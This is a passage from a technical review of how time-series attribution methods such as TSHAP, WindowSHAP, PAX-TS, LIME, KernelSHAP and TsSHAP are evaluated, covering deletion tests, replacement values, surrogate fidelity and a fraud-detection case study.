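The exceptions have more to do with the study's two evaluation schemes than with the segments. InterpretTime replaces values with random noise or with means, and ignores time steps with negative credit. AUC Difference replaces values with those of the average series from an opposing class, and ranks time steps by absolute credit.

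- **ResNet on the star data.** ResNet is a convolutional network. Three algorithms that produced very uneven segments scored worse than the others when the test inserted Gaussian noise and the background was zero. They scored better than the others when the test inserted the global mean, especially with the average background.
- **MiniRocket on the hand movements.** MiniRocket is a fast classifier that applies many convolutional filters and then a linear model. AUC Difference favoured the average background and InterpretTime favoured zeros. With the average background, the classifier's accuracy dipped slightly and then rose again as InterpretTime corrupted more of the series, which should not happen if corruption removes information.
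- **MiniRocket on recordings of a military-press exercise.** AUC Difference again favoured the average background. InterpretTime preferred zeros under some replacement rules and averages under others.

InterpretTime first trains the classifier on noisy data to prepare it for corrupted input. The segmentation study left this step out because it made the classifiers that were not neural networks less accurate. The study concludes that InterpretTime may be reliable only for neural networks that can be trained this way without losing accuracy.

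### TSHAP and the all-zero series

Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that 42 of 49 models classified an all-zero series with over 95% confidence. This matters for deletion tests too, because replacing values with zeros may add evidence for one class instead of erasing information.

They tested the effect of the background with an artificial model that counts the cycles in two bursts of a sine wave and compares the total frequency with a threshold of 60. They assigned the correct credits by hand and measured their cosine similarity to TSHAP's credits, where 1 is perfect agreement in direction.

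| Background | Average probability of the predicted class | Similarity to the assigned credits |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Average training series | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Training set | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Two bursts with a frequency of 30 each | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Agreement was better for backgrounds closer to the decision boundary. The test's design partly guarantees this result, because it assigns each burst a credit equal to its frequency minus 30. This credit compares the burst with the last background in the table, so a method that compares the series with silence was bound to disagree.

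A first comparison of methods used the same model, with the training set as background. Sliding WindowSHAP (0.909) and the basic version of TSHAP (0.906) agreed best with the assigned credits, ahead of Stationary WindowSHAP (0.802) and Dynamic WindowSHAP (0.534). Both sliding methods spread credit to irrelevant steps, so only about half of the steps they marked as relevant were correct. TSHAP ROI, which recomputes credit for whole regions, raised this share to 95% but missed more of the relevant steps. The two TSHAP versions together took 6 seconds, compared with 534 seconds for Stationary WindowSHAP.

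Le Nguyen and Ifrim used MiniRocket on five real two-class datasets. They set the 10% of time steps with the most negative credit to zero and, in a separate test, did the same to the 10% with the most positive credit. They then subtracted the predicted probability in the second test from that in the first.

| Method | Coffee | Wine | BirdChicken | ECG200 | Chinatown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
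| TSHAP | 0.424 | 0.059 | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | 0.412 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.159 | 0.174 | 0.194 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.241 | 0.338 | 0.146 | 0.180 | 0.008 | 0.183 |
| Dynamic WindowSHAP | 0.156 | 0.355 | 0.085 | 0.067 | 0.215 | 0.176 |
| Stationary WindowSHAP | 0.034 | 0.206 | 0.106 | 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.153 |
| Random credits | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.000 | −0.003 | −0.013 | 0.027 |

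TSHAP has the highest average of these methods, but the ranking changes completely from one dataset to the next. On the wine data, random credits beat both TSHAP and Sliding WindowSHAP. The test also deletes values by setting them to zero, even though Le Nguyen and Ifrim had just shown that zero is informative and rejected it as a background. TSHAP's average lead of 0.02 over Sliding WindowSHAP is therefore hard to interpret, particularly as the two methods are almost the same.

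### Replacement values that signal a class

Baer and colleagues studied the effect of replacement values that resemble one class. Suppose a classifier separates flat series from series with spikes, and the test replaces values with zero, which makes any series flatter. The prediction for a spiky series soon changes, so its explanation scores well, but the prediction for a flat series stays the same whatever the test deletes, so its explanation scores poorly even if it is equally accurate. If 90% of the test series are spiky, the average score will be high despite the low scores for flat series.

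They trained ResNet and another convolutional network, InceptionTime, on four datasets and tested five attribution methods. They used six replacement rules, including zeros, noise and local averages, and ran further tests with nine constants between −2 and 2. Zeros and local averages often gave the highest scores, but on two datasets noise did relatively well for InceptionTime and not for ResNet. The rules with the highest average scores often had the largest differences in score between classes, so an analyst who picks a rule by its average score may pick the one that most favours a single class.

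To address this, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the class averages. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average of 0.5 looks acceptable, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. The adjustment reveals the problem but doesn't fix it, because it doesn't show whether the explanations or the replacement values are the cause.

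### Effects that cancel during the test

Opposite credits can cancel inside a window, and they can do the same inside a deletion test. If two time steps contribute +0.3 and −0.3 to a probability, deleting both at once leaves the output where it was. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this favours methods that highlight only steps with the same sign. They delete one value at a time instead and add up the absolute changes along the way:

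$$CPD = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\bigr\rVert_1,$$

where $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked values and $F$ gives the class probabilities. The two steps in the example now count for 0.3 each per class instead of cancelling.

On MIMIC-III, some rankings changed sharply with the metric. ContraLSP, a method that learns which values to mask, changed more predictions than any of the 13 other methods when the test deleted 20% of the values at once, but it came last on the cumulative metric. GradientSHAP was unremarkable when the values were deleted at once but third on the cumulative metric, behind Integrated Gradients and Jang and colleagues' own extension of it.

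The cumulative metric is also biased. It counts every movement of the output, so an order that alternates between positive and negative steps scores higher than one that deletes all the steps of one sign before the other. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and ask users not to exploit the signs when ordering. The result also depends on the replacement value. Their method starts from zeros, and its lead over Integrated Gradients on MIMIC-III was 7% when the test also inserted zeros but 3% when it inserted averages.

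### PAX-TS and small changes

PAX-TS (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025), the method from the planted-signal comparison, makes small changes to values, whereas all the tests so far remove them outright. It raises or lowers the value at one time step by 1, 5 or 10% and fades the change out over the two steps on either side. In a flat series of 100, a 10% rise gives 110 at the chosen step, about 108 next to it and about 104 one step further out. To score the step's importance, PAX-TS divides the resulting change in some property of the forecast, such as its maximum or its value at a given hour, by the size of the change in the input, then averages over the six changes.

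This method keeps the input realistic and needs only six model runs per time step, plus one for the original series. It measures sensitivity near the current values, so it can miss a reading that matters because it is far above a threshold. Like leave-one-out, it can also undervalue sensors that can substitute for each other.

Kreuzer and colleagues applied the method to six trained forecasters and a naive one on ten datasets. In 24 of 60 cases, the explanations attributed the whole forecast mainly to the last time step. The average error in those cases was 96% of the error from repeating the last value, as one would expect if the explanations are right. Where the explanations showed a seasonal pattern across the whole input, the error was 42% of the naive forecaster's. The patterns came from different datasets, some much easier to forecast than others, so the errors support the explanations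 only indirectly.

The PAX-TS paper compares its method with ShapTime, which computes Shapley values for segments of a series, and with the local surrogate TS-MULE, using one sample from a financial dataset. It compares the computation required, stability and level of detail. For 20 single time steps, ShapTime needs over a million model runs and PAX-TS about 120. The comparison includes no deletion test, so it doesn't show which method finds the more important steps.

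### TempShap's reversal

*TempShap* ran a deletion test against PAX-TS, then repeated it with a different replacement for the deleted cells. The test used climate, power-transformer and exchange-rate data, with three kinds of forecaster each trained three times per dataset, or 27 training runs in all. It ranked cells on 24 stretches of each series, then deleted them a tenth at a time from 24 other stretches. The test therefore scores an average ranking applied to new data, not the explanation of any single forecast.

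The score starts from a performance measure $U$, based on squared error, which is 1 with the full input and 0 with every cell deleted:

$$S = \sum_{j} 0.8^{\,j-1}\,(U_{j-1} - U_j).$$

Early losses raise $S$ the most. If all the performance disappears in the first step, $S$ is 1. A steady decline gives about 0.45, and no change until the last tenth gives 0.13. $S$ can exceed 1 because $U$ becomes negative when the model does worse with the surviving cells than with none.

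| Ranking | Median, mean replacement | Wins over leave-one-out | Wins over PAX-TS | Median, conditional replacement | Wins over leave-one-out | Wins over PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Shapley values | 0.931 | 26 | 24 | 0.097 | 11 | 3 |
| Absolute Shapley values | 0.901 | 16 | 16 | 0.269 | 21 | 17 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | 16 | – | 0.212 | 16 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.892 | – | 10 | 0.216 | – | 11 |

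With training means as replacements, the signed Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 runs and PAX-TS in 24. Two other ways of estimating cell-level Shapley values also beat PAX-TS in 24 runs each. For the signed ranking, *TempShap* gives $p$-values below $10^{-6}$ against leave-one-out and $10^{-4}$ against PAX-TS, but these treat the 27 runs as independent, and runs that share a dataset and a type of model are not. Counting each of the nine combinations of dataset and model type once gives 9 wins out of 9 against leave-one-out and 8 out of 9 against PAX-TS, with $p$-values of about 0.004 and 0.04.

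The repeat kept the rankings and deletion order and changed only the replacement values. Each deleted cell now took its expected value given the remaining cells, under a joint normal distribution fitted to the training data. The signed ranking won only 11 runs against leave-one-out and 3 against PAX-TS. The other two Shapley estimates won 3 and 4 runs against PAX-TS. Ranking the same Shapley values by absolute size gave the best median score.

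The trending example helps explain why. If the outcome is 151, the squared-error credits are 5,000 for lag 1 and −2,500 for lag 2, so the signed ranking deletes lag 1 first. With training means, the forecast falls to 51, $U$ drops from 1 to −3, and the final score is 1.6. Deleting lag 2 first scores 1. With conditional means, the first deletion has no effect in either order, and both orders score 0.8. The signed ranking scores higher with training means because the remaining lag 2 value makes the forecast worse once lag 1 has been replaced. Conditional means remove this advantage by replacing lag 1 with a realistic value.

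The results on real data fit this account. Under mean replacement, the signed ranking had its largest leads over PAX-TS with linear forecasters on the climate data (1.95 versus 0.81) and the exchange-rate data (1.82 versus 0.98). On the power-transformer data, where one variable dominates, every method scored between 0.90 and 1.00.

Under conditional replacement, the median is 0.097, even lower than the 0.13 for a ranking that has no effect until the end. So in at least half of the runs, replacing the cells that the signed ranking put first made forecasts slightly more accurate on balance. The substitutes are averages, so they may remove noise along with information. PAX-TS probably benefits because its own nudges, like these substitutes, stay close to the real values.

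Poor reconstruction of deleted cells on the power-transformer data does not explain the reversal. *TempShap* checked how well the normal distribution reconstructed deleted cells. The distribution did worse than plain training means for 22 of 72 sets of deleted cells on the power-transformer data, and for none on the other two datasets. Leaving out the power-transformer runs makes the signed ranking look worse, with 5 wins out of 18 over leave-one-out.

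### Rankings of methods in earlier studies

The conditional test does not invalidate the mean-replacement test, because the two suit different purposes. Mean replacement suits an engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor starts to report a constant, while conditional replacement suits a forecaster deciding which readings to stop collecting. *TempShap* also computed its Shapley values by filling in means, so the conditional test put them at a disadvantage. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that tests both marginal and conditional Shapley values under both kinds of replacement.

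But the reversal limits what can be concluded from earlier rankings. The WindowSHAP and TSHAP evaluations, like most later benchmarks, replaced values without considering the values that remained. Their results measure how well each method predicts the model's response to that kind of replacement. It is unknown whether WindowSHAP would still outperform KernelSHAP with realistic substitutes, because *TempShap*'s deletion test did not include WindowSHAP.

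Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 disagree even without such a change. In *WinTSR*, Islam and Fox (2025) tested 11 methods on five recent networks and three datasets. They masked the top 5 to 15% of cells and, separately, all the others. Their own method came first on average, and feature ablation, which masks one cell at a time, came second on all three datasets. GradientSHAP came ninth on MIMIC-III, but third out of 14 on the same dataset in Jang and colleagues' cumulative test.

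The two halves of Islam and Fox's test can also rank the same method in opposite ways. On MIMIC-III, an older method called temporal saliency rescaling had by far the best scores when the test masked the cells it ranked highest, and the worst when the test masked all the others.

*NVExplain* (2026) replaced the top-ranked lags with the average of their variable and measured the share of forecast steps that passed its test of the effect. TimeSHAP passed for 99% of steps on power-transformer data and 44% on influenza data. It did better than Integrated Gradients on two of the four datasets and worse on the other two. TimeSHAP itself uses the same replacement, so these figures probably favour it.

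Reporting results for several replacement rules side by side would improve these tests with little extra work. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) does this for a classifier that describes each patch of a series by probabilities over a set of concepts. The paper deletes a patch by replacing its probabilities with zeros, equal probabilities or the training average for that position. The zeros don't add up to 1, so they aren't valid probabilities, but the classifier could in principle receive the other two.

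Explanations that beat chance on average may still be unreliable for a single series. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested its rankings on 30 series drawn at random from 174,685. On average, the rankings clearly beat a random order, both when deleting values and when restoring them. In the deletion test, however, the standard deviation between series was about as large as the average advantage. If the advantages follow a normal distribution, roughly one series in six has an explanation that does no better than a random order.

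## Comparison with LIME and other local surrogates

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs around one input. KernelSHAP works in almost the same way. If both use the same segments and replacement values, they differ mainly in how they weight the samples and in whether the fit must reproduce the prediction exactly. These differences matter when segments interact. Most published comparisons also change the segments or the replacement values, so they show which package scored better but not whether these differences in fitting were the reason.

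### How LIME explains a series

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, describe how it works on a time series:

1. It cuts the series into $M$ segments.
2. It generates random on-off patterns with one entry per segment. Segments that are off take replacement values, such as zeros or means.
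3. It runs the model on each altered series and records the output.
4. It gives each altered series a weight, which is higher the closer the series is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the output from the on-off pattern. The coefficients are the segments' credits.

*From XAI to Stories* (2026) writes the last step as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

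Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of the simple model $g$ in approximating the original model $f$, weighted by $\pi_x$ from step 4. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, so usually only a few segments keep a non-zero coefficient.

"Close" has no obvious meaning for a time series. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) asks whether it should mean neighbouring points in time or moments with a similar past. The simplest measure of closeness is the number of segments switched off.

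### Proximity weights and the Shapley kernel

KernelSHAP follows the same steps with different weights. If $s$ of the $M$ segments are present, the weight is

$$w(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

The Shapley kernel's denominator is zero when all segments are present or all are absent, so these two cases have infinite weight. In practice, KernelSHAP, unlike LIME, forces the linear model to match the prediction and the baseline exactly, which guarantees local accuracy.

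The table compares the two kinds of weight for ten segments. For LIME, it assumes that each absent segment halves the weight.

| Segments present | Shapley kernel | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exact match required | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0 | Exact match required | 0.001 |

LIME gives almost no weight to a perturbed series that keeps only one original segment, because it is far from the original series. KernelSHAP gives it as much weight as a series with only one segment missing, because Shapley values average over every order in which segments can be added, and a segment is as likely to be added first as last.

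Suppose a model outputs 1 when three segments are all present, and 0 otherwise. If a linear model is fitted to all eight on-off patterns with equal weight, each segment's coefficient is the average output with the segment present minus the average output without it. The output is 1 for one of the four patterns with the segment and for none of the four without it, so the coefficient is 1/4. The intercept is −1/4, so the linear model predicts −1/4 + 3/4 = 0.5 for the full series, although the real output is 1. The Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1.

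Proximity weights raise LIME's credits in this case, but lower them if the model instead outputs 1 when any of the three segments is present.

| Weighting | Credit per segment, all three needed | Fitted output for the full series | Credit per segment, any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Each absent segment halves the weight | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Weight almost entirely on the nearest patterns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
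| Shapley kernel | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

As the weights concentrate near the original series, LIME's credits approach those of leave-one-out and, like them, are too low for redundant information. If any one of three stretches of the series is enough to produce the prediction, removing just one has no effect, so a strongly local fit gives almost no credit to any of them.

In the first case, multiplying the proximity weight by about 0.73 for each absent segment would give 1/3 to each segment. But the linear model would then predict only 0.62 for the full series, so matching the Shapley credits does not by itself restore local accuracy.

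### When the fitting rule makes no difference

If a model's output is a sum of separate effects, one for each segment, a linear surrogate can fit it exactly however the perturbed samples are weighted. LIME without a penalty and KernelSHAP then give the same attributions, provided they use the same segments, the same replacement values and enough samples. If their attributions for a linear forecaster differ, the difference comes from the penalty, the segments, the replacement values or too few samples, not from the weighting.

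With equal weights, the two methods also give the same credits when segments interact only in pairs, although LIME's fitted output can still be wrong. The credits differ when three or more segments interact. If the output is 1 only when ten segments are all present, and 0 otherwise, the equally weighted fit gives each segment 1/512, while the Shapley value is 1/10.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* describes a version of LIME that adds noise to the input values instead of switching segments off, so its coefficients are slopes rather than contributions. Suppose a model forecasts 0.8 times lag 1, whose training mean is 10. If lag 1 is 15, its slope is 0.8 and its marginal Shapley value is 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 4. If lag 1 is 10, the slope is still 0.8 but the Shapley value is 0. Both numbers are correct, so a disagreement between them does not mean that either method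 failed.

The penalty can also change LIME's credits. Tran, Zhang and colleagues point out in *InteDisUX*, a 2025 paper on classifiers, that credits often approach zero when distant samples have very low weights. This happens in ridge regression because the penalty on large coefficients has more effect when the sample weights are small. With 1,000 samples, a segment that is on in half of them, and a penalty of 1, the segment's coefficient shrinks by 0.4% if every sample has a weight of 1, but by 80% if the weights average 0.001.

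Tran and colleagues describe another failure on pedestrian counts from a street in Melbourne's Chinatown. For some series, the classifier assigned every altered version to the same class as the original, so all segments received zero credit. Switching to KernelSHAP would not necessarily help, because the Shapley values must also add up to zero if the output stays the same when every segment is replaced. The remedy in that case is to choose different replacement values.

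### Versions of LIME for time series

LEFTIST, which Maël Guillemé and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts a series into segments of equal length and fills an absent segment with a straight line, a constant or the same stretch of another series. FZI's documentation for a Python version of LEFTIST lists "Lime" and "Shap" as alternative settings for the fit, so an analyst can change the fitting rule and keep everything else the same.

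The default settings use ten segments and 1,000 altered series. Ten segments can be kept or replaced in only 1,024 combinations, so running the model once on each combination would take about as much computation and give exact Shapley values for the chosen segments and replacements. The default explanation also shows only one segment, so the segments it leaves out may still matter.

Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, ask how to divide a series into meaningful parts, how to alter it realistically and what counts as its neighbourhood. Their method looks for change points and treats the fairly uniform stretches between them as segments. It measures closeness with dynamic time warping, a distance that compares series after stretching or shrinking parts of them in time. Tran and colleagues credit this distance with avoiding the near-zero weights of earlier versions. *Using a Local Surrogate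 Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024) ruled out LIMESegment for its own data because the method handles only one variable.

LIMESegment normally finds two change points, which leaves three segments and eight patterns of altered and unaltered segments. Running the model once on each pattern gives all the available information. Tran and colleagues object that a sample of 100 altered series consists mostly of duplicates and so gives the regression little information, but the problem is that random sampling repeats some patterns more often than others. In the three-segment example above, 100 random patterns with equal weights would give each coefficient a standard error of about 0.05 around its value of 0.25, while running each pattern once would give exactly 0.25.

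SEGAL, a 2024 method from Han Meng and colleagues, aims to make LIME's explanations more stable from run to run. It draws altered series from a generative model trained on the data, so that they resemble real series, and uses a weighting rule that is easier to tune. Conditional filling in Shapley methods also addresses the problem of unrealistic altered series.

TS-MULE keeps LIME's fitting rule and offers six ways to place the segments. Uniform segments have equal length, and exponential segments grow longer towards the newest values. SAX segments begin wherever the series moves from one band of values to another. The other three options use the matrix profile, which records how much each short stretch differs from its closest match elsewhere in the series. One of these, "slopes", puts boundaries where this difference changes sharply.

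Schlegel and colleagues tested the options on two air-quality datasets with 24 input steps and one traffic dataset with 72. For three kinds of network, they replaced the values that each explanation ranked highest with zeros. The score is the resulting change in forecast error divided by the change after replacing random values, so a score above 1 is better than random. Uniform segments did well on the short inputs, and slopes did better on the long ones. On the traffic data, slopes scored 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one, but only 0.18 for a third network, which forecast poorly.

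Exponential segments scored 0.55, 0.01 and 0.62 on the same data, worse than random for all three networks. They put more than half of the 72 steps, including the newest, into one segment, whereas TimeSHAP merges the oldest steps. The result is consistent with forecasting models relying on detail in recent values. However, the score is a weak measure because it uses absolute changes, so a replacement that improves the forecast counts as much as one that worsens it.

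### timeXplain: frequencies and summary statistics as players

All these methods give credit to stretches of time. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, use KernelSHAP with three kinds of player:

- **Time slices** have nearly equal lengths. The replacement can be zeros, averages, noise or the same slice of another series.
- **Frequency bands** divide the series into slow and fast fluctuations, with narrower bands at low frequencies. The method removes a band with a filter or replaces it with the same band from another series.
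- **Summary statistics** are the mean and standard deviation of the whole series. With just these two players, there are only four coalitions.

The choice of players, such as time slices or frequency bands, can matter more than the fitting rule. Suppose a classifier detects a faulty machine from a steady hum at one frequency. Removing any slice of the recording weakens the hum a little, so the credit spreads over the whole series and shows no clear pattern. With frequency bands as players, most of the credit should go to a single band. Mujkanovic and colleagues also warn that time slices can make a spike look important to a model that uses only frequencies, because removing the spike changes the frequencies in the series.

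Their main experiment compared eight classifiers on 33 datasets, with five series from each. They used up to 30 slices and 1,000 random patterns per explanation. They averaged over ten replacement series from each class to reduce the influence of any single replacement and keep a common class from dominating.

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the correlation between the credits for each pair of classifiers. With time slices as the players, most of the median correlations were below 0.40. One of the highest, 0.56, was between a classifier that analyses intervals of time and another that works only with frequencies. They suggest that such similarities may partly be artefacts of using the wrong kind of player. Sampling noise could also have lowered the correlations, because 30 slices can be combined in about a billion ways. The experiment has no known correct answers, so it does not test whether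 the explanations are right.

*C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to components such as the trend and changes in amplitude. A trend spans every time step, so an explanation by time step splits its credit into many small pieces. If the model takes the raw series as input, the components must recombine into exactly that series. Otherwise, the full coalition would not return the real prediction, and the credits would add up to the wrong total.

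### Tests that keep the scoring method fixed

Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, ran the most systematic test of segments and replacement values. They used five artificial datasets resembling recordings of body movement, with 5 or 17 joints over 16 or 20 frames. The players were time windows, joints, or cells that combined one joint with one window. They ran KernelSHAP with seven replacement rules, including zeros, means, values from other sequences and learned conditional models, and used the same number of coalitions for each rule. They ran WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP in their original implementations.

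Because the distributions were known, Papillon and colleagues could calculate reference Shapley values for each trained classifier. They compared each method with references of the same type, marginal or conditional. The choice of players affected the error more than the choice of replacement. Learned replacements improved the explanations only when the conditional model was accurate.

Some of the effect of the choice of players may be sampling error, because all 16 coalitions of four time windows can be evaluated, while 68 cells have far too many coalitions and must be sampled. The references also differ slightly from the standard definition, because Papillon and colleagues average the replacement values and run the model once instead of averaging the model's outputs. The two methods can give different results for a nonlinear model.

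On real recordings of walking, heartbeats and environmental sounds, two common deletion scores ranked different methods best. Both scores used each method's own replacement values, so the test differed slightly between methods.

Tran and colleagues also varied the segments but scored them all with Integrated Gradients. Their own segments gave more faithful explanations than LIMESegment's. They attribute the improvement to letting the number of segments vary between series, but their method also searches for segments that raise the same faithfulness score they use in the evaluation, which favours their segments regardless of how many there are.

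The choice of replacement values also affects LIME's explanations. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite experiments by Guillemé and colleagues in which replacement stretches from other real series gave explanations at least as faithful as constants did, and often more faithful. Mujkanovic and colleagues add that constants are better when the other series vary so much that the attributions change from run to run.

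### Head-to-head tests

An early comparison, *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019), found that LIME performed worst of the methods tested on time-series classifiers, mainly, according to the paper, because it treated every time point as a separate feature. In *TsSHAP*, Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023) summarise the same study as showing that SHAP was the most robust model-agnostic method. Because the study ran LIME without grouping time points into segments, it provides little evidence about later versions such as LEFTIST, which were designed to avoid that problem.

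Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, compared LEFTIST with GradientSHAP, other gradient methods and feature occlusion. They trained convolutional and recurrent networks on 60 artificial datasets, each with one variable and 50 time steps, and kept only the classifiers with over 90% accuracy. To measure faithfulness, they replaced sets of values with values from the data-generating process and correlated the change in output with the total credit given to each set. LEFTIST was the least faithful and most of the other methods had similar scores, but no method was best on every measure.

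Höllig and colleagues attribute LEFTIST's low score to its local surrogate. But LEFTIST was also the only feature-attribution method in the test that assigned credit to whole segments. Ten segments of a 50-step series cover five steps each, whereas the important region in some datasets covered less than 5% of the series, which is at most two steps. Even a perfectly fitted surrogate would then spread credit to at least three irrelevant steps. If the test used LEFTIST's default of showing only one segment, that would also have lowered the score, especially when the important region was long.

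Tran and colleagues compared their method with LEFTIST, LIMESegment and a third version of LIME, but not with any Shapley method. They used 12 datasets and five kinds of network, and their method was more faithful on all 12 datasets and more robust on eight. The faithfulness test reverses the order of the values in the most important segment and measures the drop in the model's confidence. Longer segments usually change more when reversed, so the score depends on segment length as well as the quality of the ranking.

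None of these tests changed only the fitting rule while keeping the segments, replacement values and on-off patterns the same. LEFTIST's "Lime" and "Shap" settings would make such a test easy. Running it on series with known interactions among three or more segments would show how much the choice of rule matters in practice.

Results on tabular data give little reason to expect either SHAP or LIME to be better on every dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a rank-based faithfulness score of 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, but 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, so the score varied much more between datasets than between methods.

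Few evaluation measures are suitable for time series, either. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) counted 52 evaluation measures in the software it reviewed, and only two of those measures were designed for time series. Both compare an explanation with a known important region, so they can't be used on most real data.

### Stability and cost

LIME and KernelSHAP results vary from run to run unless the methods use every pattern and fixed replacement values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on artificial tabular data, but that comparison did not include time series or segments.

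The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of model runs. With one fixed replacement series, LIME and KernelSHAP both need one run per pattern, and the linear fit usually adds little. If KernelSHAP averages over 100 background series, it needs 100 runs per pattern, as would LIME if it averaged in the same way. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) describes KernelSHAP's computation as growing with the square of the number of features, and LIME's as growing with the number of samples times the number of features. These formulas suggest that LIME scales better, but its estimates become noisier if the number of samples stays fixed while the number of features grows.

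Using fewer players reduces computing time much more than switching between the two rules does. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* timed three SHAP methods on the same Transformer. Its version of WindowSHAP grouped past demand into seven daily windows and used one window for each of the other variables.

| Method | Time per explanation, artificial data | Time per explanation, electricity demand | Mean error of single explanations, artificial data |
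|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 252 s | 137 s | 0.063 |
| PermutationSHAP | 1,124 s | 484 s | 0.056 |
| WindowSHAP | 7.8 s | 3.5 s | 0.049 |

WindowSHAP was more than 30 times as fast as KernelSHAP and had a smaller error. The error was measured against the process that generated the data, so part of it may come from the Transformer itself. For tree models, TreeSHAP does not sample coalitions, which makes it faster and more stable than LIME.

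### TsSHAP: explaining a copy of the forecaster

TsSHAP uses TreeSHAP to explain forecasters that are not tree models. Raykar and colleagues first train a tree model to imitate the forecaster, then apply TreeSHAP to it. This surrogate covers the whole history of the series, whereas LIME fits a linear model around a single input.

1. TsSHAP runs the forecaster at many past dates, using only the data available at each date, and collects its forecasts. It retrains classical forecasters, such as exponential smoothing, for every date.
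2. It builds a table with lags, seasonal lags, rolling means, calendar information and any outside variables, such as discounts.
3. It trains an XGBoost model to predict the collected forecasts from this table. The target is what the forecaster predicted, not what happened.
4. It applies TreeSHAP to the XGBoost model.

To explain a forecast several steps ahead, the surrogate predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. Errors accumulate this way, according to Raykar's documentation of the method. The documentation also describes training a separate surrogate for each step, which avoids the accumulation but takes longer.

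Raykar and colleagues measured how well the surrogate imitated six forecasters on five series, including clothing sales, bike rentals and US unemployment.

| Forecaster | Mean percentage difference between surrogate and forecaster |
|---|---|
| Repeats the last value | 0–2% |
| Repeats the value from the previous season | 0–7% |
| Average of the last six values | 1–12% |
| Exponential smoothing | 1–16% |
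| Prophet (trend, seasons and holidays) | 6–19% |
| XGBoost | 12–21% |

The surrogate was least accurate for the more complex forecasters, which most need explaining. On the unemployment series, it missed the XGBoost forecasts by 0.96 percentage points on average, about six times the typical monthly change in the unemployment rate. The surrogate and the forecaster were the same type of model, so the mismatch may be partly due to errors accumulating over a long forecast period.

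When TreeSHAP explains a surrogate, its credits add up to the surrogate's forecast minus its baseline, so any error in that forecast carries over to the credits. If the original model predicts 120, the surrogate predicts 110 and the baseline is 100, the credits add up to 10 and the explanation leaves out half of the 20-point rise. An analyst can easily check for this by comparing the two forecasts before reading the credits.

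A surrogate can also match the forecasts while relying on different inputs. If lags 1 and 2 are strongly correlated and the forecaster uses only lag 1, a tree model trained on its outputs could use lag 2 instead and be almost as accurate. TreeSHAP would then credit a lag that the forecaster ignores, and comparing the forecasts would not reveal the error. Zhao and Ma's LightGBM copy of an AutoGluon forecaster, described earlier, has the same limitation.

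TsSHAP identified the right information for simple forecasters, where the correct explanation is known. It gave most of the credit to the last value for the forecaster that repeats it, and to the value from 52 weeks earlier for the seasonal forecaster. For the six-value average, it credited mainly the rolling-mean column and did not divide the credit among the six lags.

Raykar and colleagues also report a faithfulness score, which they computed by altering the series and correlating the change in the forecast with the change in the sum of the credits. For explanations of single forecasts, the score averaged 0.65 for the moving-average forecaster and ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 for XGBoost. But local accuracy makes the credits sum to the surrogate's forecast minus the baseline. If the baseline stays the same, the score only measures whether the surrogate's forecasts move with those of the original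 forecaster, and it would not change if all the credit went to the wrong lag.

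## Case studies and user tests

Many case studies support an explanation by showing that experts find it sensible. This is weak evidence, because experts may also find a wrong explanation sensible. A few studies compared the attributions with other evidence, such as an audit, a retrained model or forecasts on new data. These comparisons supported some conclusions and undermined others.

### Bank account takeovers

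Bento and colleagues used TimeSHAP to explain a recurrent network that detects account takeovers, in which a criminal gets into someone's bank account and makes payments from it. The data contain about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% are logins, 20% transactions and 10% "enrollments", such as a password change. On test data, the network caught 79.9% of frauds and wrongly flagged 0.89% of legitimate cases.

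The best-known result is that pruning with TimeSHAP could cut the median history length of flagged accounts to 10% of its original value. The average fell only to 18%, from 182.1 events to 32.9, because some histories hardly shrank. The result also covers only accounts that the network flagged. In other accounts, a long record of ordinary payments may keep the score low, so the result does not show that a bank can discard old events.

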